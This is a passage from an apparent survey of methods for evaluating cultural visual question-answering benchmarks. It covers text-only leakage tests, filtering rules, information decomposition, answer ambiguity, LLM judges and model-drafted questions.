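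Some models accept no prompt without a picture, so researchers sometimes have to send a filler. *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of models with people, gave some models text alone and others a plain grey picture. A filler can affect the results, since a model may describe the filler or decline to answer. Researchers could check whether the filler matters by running both versions on a model that accepts both.

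### How much of the score survives

For PoVisLE, Kołos and colleagues removed the picture but kept the prompt and the scoring rules. The overall score, which averages the three question formats, fell by 32.00 to 47.68 points across six model settings.

This fall is the visual gain, the full score minus the text-only score. It depends partly on how high the model's full score was, so a weak model can have a small gain even on excellent questions. A second measure is the share of the above-chance score that survives without the pictures:

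share = (text-only score − chance) / (full score − chance)

Random guessing scores 16.79% on PoVisLE overall. Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning scored 71.45% with the pictures and 31.80% without them. Its margin over random guessing without the pictures was therefore (31.80 − 16.79) / (71.45 − 16.79), or about 27%, of its margin with them.

| Model setting | With pictures | Without pictures | Visual gain (points) | Share that survives |
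|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 71.45% | 31.80% | 39.65 | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning | 66.78% | 28.54% | 38.24 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.93% | 27.94% | 37.99 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.57% | 17.89% | 47.68 | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | 58.60% | 21.45% | 37.15 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 58.25% | 26.25% | 32.00 | 23% |

These shares are probably too high, because the overall chance level of 16.79% uses the 0.38% baseline for multiple choice, which is too low for a model that keeps choosing the same option. With baselines of 25% for multiple choice, 50% for yes/no and 0% for open-ended items, overall chance is 25%, and Qwen's surviving share drops from 27% to about 15%.

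The results are easier to interpret when the formats are separated. Without the pictures, the six settings scored 48% to 54% on yes/no items, which is close to chance. On multiple choice they scored 4% to 29%, so even the best setting did only slightly better than a consistent guesser would.

The open-ended items give the clearest evidence of leakage, because random guessing scores zero on them. Without the pictures, Qwen with reasoning correctly answered 73 of the 603 open-ended test items (12.11%), which is 19% of its score with the pictures. The annotators had already rewritten or removed questions that models answered without the picture, but these 73 remained, possibly because the models used in that review were worse at guessing.

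### When a model declines to guess

Claude Sonnet 5 lost nearly all of its above-chance score. On multiple choice it fell to 4.35%, while the other five settings scored between 12% and 29%. Its score was above the 0.38% for random guessing but far below that of a model that sticks to the same answer however the options are ordered. So Claude must often have changed its choice when the order changed, or given no valid choice.

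There is some reason to suspect refusals. Kołos and colleagues used a model to classify the open-ended answers that models gave with the pictures. It labelled 7.3% of Claude's answers as refusals, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.4's and none of those from Qwen with reasoning. They give no such figures for the runs without pictures, where a model has more reason to refuse. Claude's replies were also limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a reply that began by explaining that the picture was missing could have been cut off before it reached an answer. But GPT-5.4 had the same limit, and Claude's 48% on yes/no items suggests it usually answered those.

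Circular evaluation magnifies the effect of refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 23.95% on multiple choice without the pictures. If Claude could guess as well but answered every rotation for only 18% of the items, it would score about 4.35%. On four-option items, Claude would only have to refuse 35% of the prompts at random for this to happen, because 0.65⁴ is about 0.18.

Refusals can hide leakage. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, reports that models that at first refused to answer without the video readily answered after slight changes to the prompt. A researcher can tell the model that the picture is missing, ask for its best guess, and report how often it still refuses. But the prompt then differs from the one in the normal test.

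This problem may grow, since users would want a model to decline to answer when it has not received a picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes a way to train models to do so. A model that had learned this well would score close to zero on a text-only test even if every question could be answered from its text alone.

### Stronger models guess better

When the picture is withheld, many current models describe a picture they have not received and reason from that description instead of refusing to answer. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models typically kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on widely used visual benchmarks when they had no pictures. It defines a mirage-score as the accuracy without the pictures divided by the accuracy with them. This score was above 50% for every pairing of model and benchmark.

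The mirage-score does not correct for guessing. On a four-option benchmark, a model that scores 75% with the pictures and 25% by guessing without them has a mirage-score of 33%, even though nothing has leaked. PoVisLE's mirage-scores range from 27% for Claude to 45% for Qwen without reasoning, so it depends on its pictures more than those general benchmarks do.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation for why models guess so well. Their training data contain no examples with the picture missing, so a model may fill the gap with the pictures that usually accompany such a question. In symbols, its answer follows

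p(a | q) = Σᵥ p(v | q) · p(a | v, q)

where *q* is the question, *a* an answer and *v* a possible picture. The model weights each possible picture by how likely it is given the question. Pictures tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, so the model imagines noteworthy things. Writers of cultural questions also favour famous dishes and festivals, and the imagined picture may often match the real one.

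Other recent tests also found that models can answer many questions correctly without the visual input. For *MMGist* (2026), researchers gave five models from different companies only the text of the questions. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. *Watch Before You Answer* reports that GPT-5 scored 57.1% without any visual input on the video benchmark MMVU, and that larger models still outperformed smaller ones when the researchers removed the videos.

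*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traces many of the scores that models kept without the pictures to models that gave the same answer every time, which happened to be a common correct answer. On a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma-4-31B scored 100% without the pictures. Designers can catch the repeated-answer problem by calculating the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer, and rotating the options should expose any clue in their position.

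A benchmark can produce low scores when the pictures are removed. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the pictures and 5% to 9% without them. But the researchers tested only open models without the pictures. The proprietary models were much stronger on the hardest questions, so they might also have guessed better.

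A text-only result applies to the models of its time, because a model with little knowledge of a culture cannot infer many answers from the wording. The tests on CulturalVQA and K-Viscuit used models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 scored only 43% on CulturalVQA's Nigerian questions even with the pictures. If it also did badly without them, the cause could be missing cultural knowledge, and a newer model or a well-informed Nigerian might still be able to answer from the wording. Giving the questions to people from the culture without the pictures would be a stricter test.

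Rerunning an old check with a new model can mislead, because the model may have trained on the published questions and answers and so could succeed without the picture even if the wording contains no clues. The old model may also no longer be available. For *HumanVQA*, the researchers had lost access to Gemini 2.5, so they compared its earlier answers with those that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave without pictures. The difference between the two scores reflects the change of model as well as the missing picture.

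Removing the whole picture also does not show how much of it a model needs. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan (2026) removed many of the image tokens, the pieces a model divides a picture into, and found that scores on a popular test of visual errors barely fell. A blurred purple shape on a banana leaf might be enough to suggest puto bumbong. Researchers could blur or cover the picture in stages to see which details matter.

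### Filtering item by item

A text-only test of a whole benchmark estimates how much of it can be answered without the pictures, but does not identify which items. The average can also hide large differences between subjects. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the visual gain ranged from 1 to 77 points across ten subject areas. To clean up a benchmark, its authors need a rule for judging individual items, and any such rule will misjudge some of them.

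In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) built M2CQA, a benchmark with pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. A language model wrote draft multiple-choice questions, and the researchers gave these to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the pictures. They dropped any question that both models answered correctly.

The rule removes some good items by chance. If a four-option item can't be answered without the picture except by guessing, two models guessing independently will both be right 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. M2CQA's draft items had three options, which raises that share to 11%. The rule also misses many bad items. If each model can answer a bad item 70% of the time without the picture, again independently, both do so only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and the rule keeps the item the other 51%.

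| Item | Removed if the models guess independently | Removed if they always give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, four options | 6% | 25% |
| Sound, three options | 11% | 33% |
| Leaky, each model right 70% of the time | 49% | 70% |

Real models are probably somewhere between the two columns, because they learn from similar text and share some preferences.

Suppose a draft benchmark has 1,000 four-option items, and 200 of them are leaky in this way. If the models are independent, the rule removes 98 leaky items and 50 sound ones. That leaves 852 items, 102 of them leaky, so the leaky share falls only from 20% to 12%.

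Using more answers per item reduces both errors. *MMGist* sampled eight answers from each of five models, or 40 per item. If all 40 were independent, a rule that removed items with at least half of the answers right would, in this example, wrongly remove fewer than 1% of the sound items and miss fewer than 1% of the leaky ones. But a model often repeats its guess. If each model gave the same answer all eight times, the 40 answers would amount to only five guesses, and the rule would remove 10% of the sound items and miss 16% of the leaky ones. Adding different models therefore helps more than sampling the same ones again.

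Filters work worst on yes/no questions. Two independent guessers will both be right on a quarter of the questions that do need the picture, so a filter that removes every question both get right would discard far too many good ones. It is better to pair each question with a second picture that changes the answer, as in VQA v2.

After filtering out items that models answer correctly without the picture, authors should measure the text-only score with models that were not used for the filtering. Suppose two models are used to filter four-option items that all need the picture. Without it, each model can only guess, and scores 25% on average. If they guess independently, both are right on 1/16 of the items. Once those items are removed, each model is right on 3/16 of the original items, out of the 15/16 that remain. Its score is then 20%, which is below chance even though the questions are no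 better than before.

A filter can also change what a benchmark covers. Models know more about some cultures than others, so they will guess more of the answers about familiar cultures without the picture, and the filter will remove more of those items. The remaining questions about those cultures will then be harder than the original set. Authors can check for this by reporting how many items they removed for each country. They can also keep every item and report a separate score for those that a model missed without the picture, as *HumanVQA* did.

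As a further check, Mousi and colleagues turned each retained question into one true and two false statements and asked human annotators whether judging a statement required the picture. On a sample of about 15% of the data, the annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.996, where 1 is complete agreement) and rarely found a statement that could be judged without the picture. But a statement can refer to a picture and still be predictable without it. For example, one true statement says that a lantern and warm lights most likely represent Ramadan celebrations, and its false versions name Christmas Eve and Diwali. Anyone who knows that the pictures come from the Middle East and North Africa would choose Ramadan. Mousi and colleagues also show a similar lantern in a snowy scene, where always choosing Ramadan would fail because the correct answer is Christmas Eve.

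### Separating what the picture and the question contribute

A high visual gain shows that the picture helps, but not that the model has to combine it with the question. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates the information the picture provides on its own from the information available only by combining the two. It starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit.

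The two lanterns make a simple example. Suppose that a benchmark pairs each picture equally often with each of two statements:

| | "This represents Ramadan" | "This represents Christmas Eve" |
|---|---|---|
| Ramadan lantern | True | False |
| Christmas lantern | False | True |

Someone who has only the picture or only the statement cannot tell whether the answer is "true" or "false". Each provides zero bits of information about the answer on its own, but the two together provide one bit, which is enough to settle it. Logicians call this pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two things match, an exclusive-or.

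The decomposition divides the total information about the answer into four parts:

| Part | Where the information is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant (R) | In the picture and also in the question | "How many pieces are on this plate of three rice cakes?" |
| Unique to the question (U_Q) | Only in the question | Both statements, but only Ramadan lanterns |
| Unique to the picture (U_V) | Only in the picture | Pictures of many foods, always with "What is the name of this food?" |
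| Synergistic (S) | Only in the combination | Both lanterns with both statements |

With *V* for the picture, *Q* for the question and *A* for the answer, the parts add up as follows:

- I(V; A) = R + U_V
- I(Q; A) = R + U_Q
- I(V, Q; A) = R + U_V + U_Q + S

A text-only test corresponds to the second line. Subtracting that line from the third gives the visual gain in bits, U_V + S. A set of plain naming questions can therefore have as large a visual gain as the lantern set, even though nobody needs to read the naming questions to answer them.

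Testing a model without the question helps show whether the visual gain comes from information unique to the picture or from combining the picture with the question. On PoVisLE's multiple-choice items, Qwen with reasoning scored 66% with the full input, 29% without the picture and 56% without the question. The picture adds 37 points, and most of that gain remains when the model sees only the picture and the options. This suggests that much of the gain is unique to the picture, though the estimate is rough because percentages of correct answers don't add up as bits of information do.

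Even exact measurements of all three quantities would not determine the four parts because, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out, there are three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves only S − R, so a result of zero could mean no synergy or equal amounts of synergy and redundancy.

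Researchers therefore need a further definition, and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains a common one. The synergy is the real data set's total minus the smallest total among all imaginary data sets in which the picture and the question are each related to the answer exactly as in the real one. In the lantern example, a coin toss decides each answer in one of these imaginary data sets. Its total is zero bits, so the synergy is one bit.

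These quantities are much harder to estimate for a real benchmark. The lantern set has four combinations that one can count, but most benchmark pictures appear with only one or two questions, too few to calculate frequencies. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a model's own predicted probabilities, with the picture or the text masked, rather than the correct answers. The result therefore describes the model more than the benchmark. A model that ignores pictures would show no synergy even on the lantern set, and one that combines the picture and the question to reach a wrong answer could show a lot.

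Mutual information is also an average over many items, so judging a single question takes extra assumptions. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), which aims to diagnose benchmarks item by item, presents the decomposition as a conceptual tool. Benchmark authors can use it that way by recording whether strong models answer each item without the picture, without the question, and with both.

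The decomposition also can't show whether a benchmark needs cultural knowledge, because its only two sources are the picture and the question, and the cultural knowledge is in the person or model that answers. Suppose that a set of pictures shows plates with different numbers of cakes in different colours, and half of the questions ask for the number and half for the colour. Every answer depends on both the picture and the question, so the synergy is high, but someone from outside the culture can answer them all. The outsider test is still needed to check whether an item requires cultural knowledge.

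## What if more than one answer is right?

All of these tests compare an answer with an accepted one. But a question that needs both the picture and cultural knowledge can still have several right answers, so a model, or a person from the culture, can lose a point for a right answer that isn't the accepted one. This problem has four common causes.

| Cause | Example | Answers that could all be right |
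|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | "Where is this monument located?" | Quito, Ecuador, South America |
| Local and general names | What a picture of naan shows | Naan, Indian bread, bread |
| Spelling | The name of an Ethiopian festival | Meskel, Meskal, Maskal |
| Variation within a country | The local name for a drum in Nigeria | Ìlù, Igba |

### Writing questions with one answer

Under the CVQA guidelines, a question should make clear how specific its answer must be. Romero and colleagues reject "Where is this monument located?" because the answer could be a city, a province or a country, and accept "In which city is this monument located?" One of their approved examples breaks this rule. It shows the Aztec sun stone and asks where the piece is on display. The accepted answer is the National Museum of Anthropology, but "Mexico City" is also correct, and only the answer options make clear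 that the writer wanted a particular site. Asking "In which museum?" would have fixed this.

Answer options do not always rule out a second right answer. Another approved example shows a Malaysian altar to the deity Datuk Gong and asks which religion its users practise. The accepted answer is Taoism, and Buddhism is one of the distractors. Many Malaysian Chinese combine the two, so someone who prays at such an altar could truthfully choose Buddhism.

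For CulturalVQA, Awal and colleagues told annotators to use English names for universal things, such as "coriander leaves" instead of "dhaniya patta", and local names for cultural ones, such as "naan" instead of "bread". Annotators also had to be precise, writing "Oolong tea" if the picture shows which tea it is. These rules make answers easier to compare, but they leave the annotator to decide what is universal. Coriander leaves and naan are both everyday parts of Indian cooking. The main difference is that English has its own word for the leaves and borrowed the word for the bread.

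Borrowed words can have more than one spelling. CulturalVQA is entirely in English, so an annotator who thinks of a word in Amharic or Persian has to write it in English letters, which Awal and colleagues acknowledge works badly for some terms. CVQA's local-language questions, in 13 scripts, avoid this problem, but its English version does not. For example, the Korean stone bowl spelled "dolsot" in CVQA is "tolsot" in an older system of romanisation.

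### How far insiders agree

Awal and colleagues had at least three answers from insiders for 1,455 of their 2,378 questions. They used a model to judge whether each answer matched another answer to the same question, then averaged the results. If two of three people give the same answer, the question scores 67%, and if all three differ, it scores zero. Country averages ranged from about 55% to 85%, with Rwanda (56.05%) and Nigeria (61.76%) lowest.

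For one Nigerian question, three people had to give the local name of the object that people in the picture are beating. They answered "Ìlù" (Yoruba), "Igba" (Igbo) and "drums", so all three recognised the object and knew a name for it. For a Rwandan question about which part of the country farmers grow more of the pictured crops in, the answers were three different districts, Gisagara, Gicumbi and Nyamagabe. Here people may not have known the answer, since the instructions told them to give their best guess if they were unsure.

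The question about the drum needs more accepted answers or clearer wording, while the one about the crops should probably be removed. Awal and colleagues also had annotators mark whether they thought each answer was correct ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), which could help distinguish such cases. Disagreement suggests real variation when the annotators are confident, and guessing when they are unsure.

A split between two names in each country could not explain such low scores. Suppose half the population uses one name for everything and the other half uses another. Among any three answers, at least two must match. All three match a quarter of the time, so the average score is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 67%, or 75%. Bringing the average down to 56% would take three equally common names for every object. The low scores therefore probably also reflect guesses, vague questions and mistakes by the judge.

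How often people from a culture agree with each other also limits how well we can expect a model to score. GPT-4 scored 46% on the Rwandan questions, which is far below 100% but only 10 points below the 56% that Rwandans scored against each other.

### Three ways to mark the same answer

Awal and colleagues' judge, LAVE, gives GPT-4 the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, and tells it to act as an expert cultural anthropologist. GPT-4 rates the answer as either correct and precise, or incorrect, irrelevant or imprecise. These ratings matched people's judgments for 79% of GPT-4's own answers, 76% of InternVL's and 73% of Gemini's.

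People therefore disagreed with roughly a quarter of the judge's decisions. Its mistakes seem to lean one way, so they probably don't cancel out in an average. In a separate study, five people rated each of the three models' answers to the Indian questions and tended to be more generous than LAVE. Their five-level scale distinguished answers that were too general from answers that were wrong.

The table shows how each method would probably mark answers to a question about the name of the bread in a picture of naan. In the last column, a program accepts only the exact string "naan".

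| Answer | Five-level human scale | LAVE | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| naan | Completely correct | Correct | Correct |
| nan | Completely correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Indian bread | Correct but not culturally specific | Wrong | Wrong |
| food | Correct but neither culturally specific nor precise | Wrong | Wrong |
| dosa | Completely incorrect | Wrong | Wrong |

Kołos and colleagues chose exact matching for PoVisLE and took several steps to make it fairer. Each question states the form of the answer, for example one word in the nominative case, because Polish nouns change their endings. Some questions have several accepted answers. During development, annotators also read models' answers and added correct ones that the program had rejected.

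The program still requires Polish diacritics everywhere and correct capitals where they matter. It accepts "powstanie warszawskie" (the Warsaw Uprising) but rejects "Powstanie Warszawskie", because standard Polish writes the name in lower case. This is reasonable in a question about spelling, but in a question about history, a model can identify the right event and get no credit. A Pole could easily make the same mistake, since both words are capitalized in the name of Warsaw's museum about the uprising.

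The error labels behind Claude's refusal rate can also be used to estimate roughly how many answers were marked wrong only for their form. On the open-ended test questions, 54.89% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers were correct, 26.70% contained false information and 7.30% were refusals. That leaves at least 11% that failed only because of their format, language or spelling. The same calculation gives at least 8% for GPT-5.4. Counting these answers as correct would raise Claude from 55% to about 66% and GPT-5.4 from 57% to about 64%, putting Claude ahead.

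These labels are only a rough guide because a language model assigned them, but a much larger study with human markers supports the same conclusion. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from 62 communities and had native speakers mark 68,067 different answers from models. One riddle from Luxembourg is "The black party", and the reference answer is "CSV", the initials of the Christian Social People's Party. A program that accepts only "CSV" would reject the party's full name. Nguyen and colleagues found that exact matching missed many valid answers and changed the ranking of the models.

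### Can a language model judge cultural answers?

Kołos and colleagues avoided a model judge because it may share the cultural bias the benchmark is meant to measure. A model trained on very little Igbo may not recognize "Igba" as a right answer, whether it is answering the question or grading. *Jury Duty* adds that a judge's cultural leanings become part of the score, where readers cannot see them.

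Several studies have since compared judges with people. Many of them report kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. All but one of the studies below used only text.

The most favourable results come from tasks with a clear right answer. For *CURE* (2025), three trained annotators marked 400 answers to cultural questions. The judge agreed with them on whether an answer was correct almost as much (0.79) as they agreed with each other (0.82). *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that two judges agreed with people about 86% of the time on whether a response followed a documented social norm. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. Nguyen and colleagues found that their judges agreed with native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81.

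These averages don't show how often judges reject valid answers that differ from the reference, which matters for ambiguous questions. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the judges wrongly rejected 25% to 29% of such answers, but only about 5% of the plainly correct ones. If a tenth of a model's correct answers differ from the reference, a judge like this rejects about 7% of all the model's correct answers, and if half do, it rejects about 16%. Models that use less common names would therefore score lower than equally knowledgeable models that use the expected ones. Judges may also struggle with distinctions between subgroups of a culture, which were involved in 38% of the 78 cases in *CURE* where the judge and the annotators disagreed most.

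Judges did worse when they had more freedom in assessing cultural content. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked models to explain Igbo customs in a few sentences. A judge agreed well with a native speaker about language quality (a weighted kappa of 0.833) but hardly at all about cultural accuracy (0.112). The native speaker's average accuracy score was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the judge's was 0.574. The kappa for accuracy is low partly because the native speaker gave nearly everything a zero, and kappa tends to be low when almost all the marks are the same. A single strict marker could also explain some of the gap. Even so, the judge gave credit for many explanations that the native speaker considered wrong.

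*DIWALI* (2025) also found judges too generous. Two small models gave texts adapted for Indian readers higher marks for cultural relevance than five human evaluators did. Newer and larger models might do better, but the problem remains. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared ratings of AI-generated stories with pictures from five judges, including GPT-5.5, and from members of five African communities. Agreement varied by community, and no judge's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with those of the AmaXhosa. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether judges can spot cultural errors, cites earlier work in which judges often gave middling scores in languages with little training data.

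The objection from Kołos and colleagues is therefore strongest when grading depends on the judge's own knowledge. A list of reference answers from insiders supplies much of what is needed. If the list for the Nigerian drum includes both "Ìlù" and "Igba", the judge only has to compare words. If it includes only "Ìlù", recognizing "Igba" as correct requires some knowledge of Igbo. Benchmark designers can reduce the risk of rejecting correct answers by collecting more reference answers and having people check a sample of the judge's rejections, particularly for less documented cultures.

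### Whose answer counts?

The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is to drop every question on which insiders disagree. This makes the scoring reliable but changes which version of the culture the benchmark covers. Suppose 70% of people in a country use one name for each object, 30% use another, and three random people from the country check each question.

| Rule | Questions kept | Kept questions with the less common name as the answer |
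|---|---|---|
| The first person decides | 100% | 30% |
| At least two must agree | 100% | 22% |
| All three must agree | 37% | 7% |

Stricter agreement rules remove more of the minority's usage. If a group makes up 10% of the country, its usage remains in about 3% of questions when two of three people must agree, and in almost none when all three must. The remaining questions look uncontroversial because the people who would have disputed them were outvoted.

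Benchmarks commonly keep only the items on which most annotators agree. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell from a picture that a behaviour is offensive. In Japan, for example, a gift plate with four fish is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", but a plate with three is harmless. Three people from the relevant country labelled each pair of pictures, and the team kept only pairs for which a majority agreed on the labels. Together with other checks, such as whether the pictures matched their descriptions, this reduced 8,456 candidate pairs to 3,272. Yerukola and colleagues acknowledge that norms often vary within a country.

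Requiring answers to be shared nationwide could remove most of the questions for some countries. *Common to Whom?* (2026) surveyed people from different regions of India about everyday culture, and only 39.4% of the questions had an answer that all the regions shared. A benchmark limited to those questions would leave out much of what any one Indian knows about everyday culture.

In PoVisLE, Kołos and colleagues tell annotators to avoid answer options that are right in one region and wrong in another. A question about a picture of potatoes, for example, could not list both *ziemniaki*, the standard word, and *pyry*, the word used around Poznań. But they also wanted to avoid a view of Poland centred on the capital, and 70 of their questions are about dialects and regional words. The 16 members of the annotation team came from 11 of Poland's 16 provinces. However, 11 of the members gave Mazovia,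 the province around Warsaw, as the region where they now live or that they know well, and nobody was over 40. Few of them would therefore have defended a word used only by older people in the countryside.

Kołos and colleagues also worry that treating a shared practice as belonging to one country penalises correct answers. A Polish annotator may accept only *pierogi* for the filled dumplings that Poles share with Ukrainians. A Ukrainian looking at the same photograph might say *varenyky*, and the picture may contain nothing to show that this is wrong. An annotator from a neighbouring country could catch many such cases. Kołos and colleagues mostly handle them by making the required answer more specific or turning the question into a closed one, which they acknowledge makes scoring more reliable but reduces flexibility.

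Accepting several answers keeps more of the variation. The 2015 VQA data set had ten human answers per question and gave full credit for any answer that at least three people had given, with partial credit for rarer ones. If five Nigerians wrote "Ìlù", four wrote "Igba" and one wrote "drums", both local names would earn full credit. But this method needs many annotators per question. CulturalVQA has only about three answers per question, and finding ten annotators in Rwanda would have been even harder.

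Another solution is to label questions by region instead of by country. *RegioZH* (2026), which tests regional varieties of Chinese, used three annotators from each region. Reviewers voted to keep, revise or remove each item, and the team discarded those that a majority rejected, which left 2,607. An expression from one region did not need the approval of people from the others. Uzor and colleagues similarly asked models to answer as people from the Igbo states of Imo, whose speech is the reference point for standard Igbo, and Ebonyi, whose dialect is less documented. But they also changed or removed any item on which their native speakers could not agree, so some local variation may have been lost before testing.

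Question writers can also name the group they are asking about. "What do Yoruba speakers call this instrument?" has far fewer right answers than a question about the "local parlance" of a country with hundreds of languages. But naming the group also makes the answer easier to guess, since a model might try the Yoruba word for "drum" without seeing the picture. Writers who add a group's name should therefore rerun the text-only test.

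## Can language models write the questions?

Questions that meet all these conditions take native speakers a long time to write, so some teams have had language models draft them and people check them. In 2024, two teams that tried this reached opposite conclusions. Park and colleagues built K-Viscuit this way and recommend the method, while Awal and colleagues abandoned a first version of CulturalVQA because the questions GPT-4 drafted were too easy.

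### From a picture to a checked question

Park and colleagues made K-Viscuit in five steps:

1. They chose ten everyday subjects, such as food and games, from the chapters of the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a collection of word lists for comparing languages.
2. Korean annotators collected openly licensed pictures, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. No object could appear more than twice in a category, and the annotators left out symbols such as a fireworks emoji for "celebration".
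3. For each category, people wrote example questions and options for at least three pictures.
4. GPT-4-Turbo received each picture with the object's name, background notes, the examples and a list of guidelines. One prompt asked for a naming question and another for five questions about cultural knowledge, each with three distractors similar to the right answer.
5. Native speakers selected the drafts that best captured the culture and corrected them where necessary.

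Park and colleagues do not say how many drafts they rejected, but the prompt allows a rough estimate. Five drafts for each of the 237 pictures would make 1,185 questions about cultural knowledge, and the benchmark has 420, so by that count about 35% were approved. Most of the rejected drafts were apparently accurate, since Park and colleagues say that the drafts often got the facts right but missed the cultural subtleties they wanted. They also say that the approved drafts needed little revision.

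Park and colleagues illustrate the selection with yutnori, a board game in which players throw four sticks, each with a flat side and a rounded side.

| What the draft asks | Options | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature lets a player move backward | Do, Mo, Geol, Back Do | Kept |
| Which throw has three rounded sides and one flat side facing up | Gae, Geol, Yut, Do | Kept |
| In which season people play this game | Spring, Summer, Autumn, Winter | Rejected |

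Neither of the questions the checkers kept needs the picture. Anyone who can read English can match "backward" to "Back Do", and a Korean can name the throw from its description. The rejected question comes closer to needing both the picture and cultural knowledge, because a person has to recognise the game and know that Koreans play it at Lunar New Year, in winter. The checkers may have had good reasons to drop it, since people can play yutnori at any time of year and the prompt discouraged questions about traditional celebrations. Still, the example suggests that they mainly checked how Korean a question was and paid less attention to whether it could be answered without the picture.

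### The case for drafting with a model

Park and colleagues argue that writing every question by hand is slow and expensive, especially when a team extends a benchmark to a new culture. They also argue that human writers suffer from cognitive fixation, a tendency to keep returning to the same ideas. A model that suggests five questions at once might produce some that the annotators would have missed.

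Drafting questions with a language model is cheap, but checking them can cost far more. Urailertprasert, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2024) spent less than $15 on GPT-4 for *SEA-VQA*, a benchmark of 1,999 questions about Southeast Asia. That is about $0.008 per question, whereas a local labelling platform would have charged more than $0.28. But the $0.008 does not include checking. At $12 an hour, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each draft costs $0.40 per draft, about fifty times as much as generating it. If only one draft in three passes, checking costs $1.20 per finished question. Park and colleagues acknowledge that manual verification can be a considerable burden.

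There is less evidence that models produce more varied questions. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the knowledge that their questions require, which ranged from brewing methods to the symbols of Korean universities, but they did not compare this with the knowledge required by human-written questions about the same pictures. Models also produce duplicate questions. To avoid this, Urailertprasert and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 20 questions at a time. They tried batches of up to 30, and 20 was the largest size at which the questions stayed on the subject of culture.

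Park and colleagues also note that GPT-4-Turbo answered a sample of the questions about as well as Koreans did, and take this as a sign that drafting questions with models is more effective than relying on individual annotators. But a model that answers questions well may still write poor ones.

### The first version of CulturalVQA

Awal and colleagues originally wanted to cover about 100 countries, which was too many for questions written by hand. By March 2024 they had a version for 12 countries, with questions that GPT-4 had drafted from CANDLE's statements about cultures and from text about each picture, such as captions, lists of objects and the names that Google Lens found.

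GPT-4 then scored above 90% on the questions for countries such as India, Germany and Poland, and LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, scored nearly as high. Awal and colleagues examined the questions and found that a rough idea of the picture was enough to answer them and that few tested cultural nuance. They turned to human writers, and concluded that human input is irreplaceable "at least for now".

The drafting method may explain the result. Awal and colleagues mention only text as input, so GPT-4 apparently wrote the questions without seeing the pictures. A model given only the caption "a woman in a sari holding a lamp" cannot ask about the border of the sari or how she holds the lamp. Anyone who sees roughly what the caption describes can therefore answer the model's questions.

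The human-written questions were harder than the drafts and separated the models more clearly. GPT-4 scored 70% on the final Indian questions and 62% on the German ones, while LLaVA-NeXT scored 43% and 49%. Part of the change could come from the format, because the final questions are open-ended. Answer options would have made the drafts easier, but Awal and colleagues do not say whether the drafts had them.

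Awal and colleagues see the same weakness in K-Viscuit, where GPT-4-Turbo, which drafted the questions, scored 80.82% and GPT-4o scored 89.50%. High scores alone don't show a flaw, because cultural questions are supposed to be easy for anyone with the relevant knowledge, and these models may know a lot about Korea. A better test is to compare K-Viscuit with questions that people wrote about the same country. Park and colleagues ran four open models on both K-Viscuit and the Korean part of CVQA.

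| Model | CVQA, Korean part (written by people) | K-Viscuit (drafted by GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 57.9% | 57.1% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| Idefics2-8B | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 72.4% | 68.0% |

The drafted questions were no easier than the human-written ones, and perhaps slightly harder. CVQA's weak distractors, such as Seattle in a list of Korean cities, may account for some of the difference. Model-drafted questions therefore don't have to be easy. K-Viscuit differed from the abandoned version in several ways. GPT-4-Turbo had the pictures and human-written examples, and native speakers were selective. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most.

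### Statements, templates and synthetic pictures

Mousi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write M2CQA's draft questions from a picture, its description and its category. GPT-4.1 also wrote the true and false statements based on those questions. For a picture of a khanjar, an Arabian dagger, the true statement is that the weapon is a traditional khanjar. The false ones are that it is a ceremonial sword for traditional dances and that it is a hunting knife for outdoor survival. A model has to accept the true statement and reject both false ones, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight.

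The annotators who judged whether a sample of the statements required the picture also judged whether each statement was correct. Their labels for correctness matched 78% of the time, less often than their labels for whether the picture was required. Mousi and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-4.1's statements the annotators judged wrong, so the error rate is unknown.

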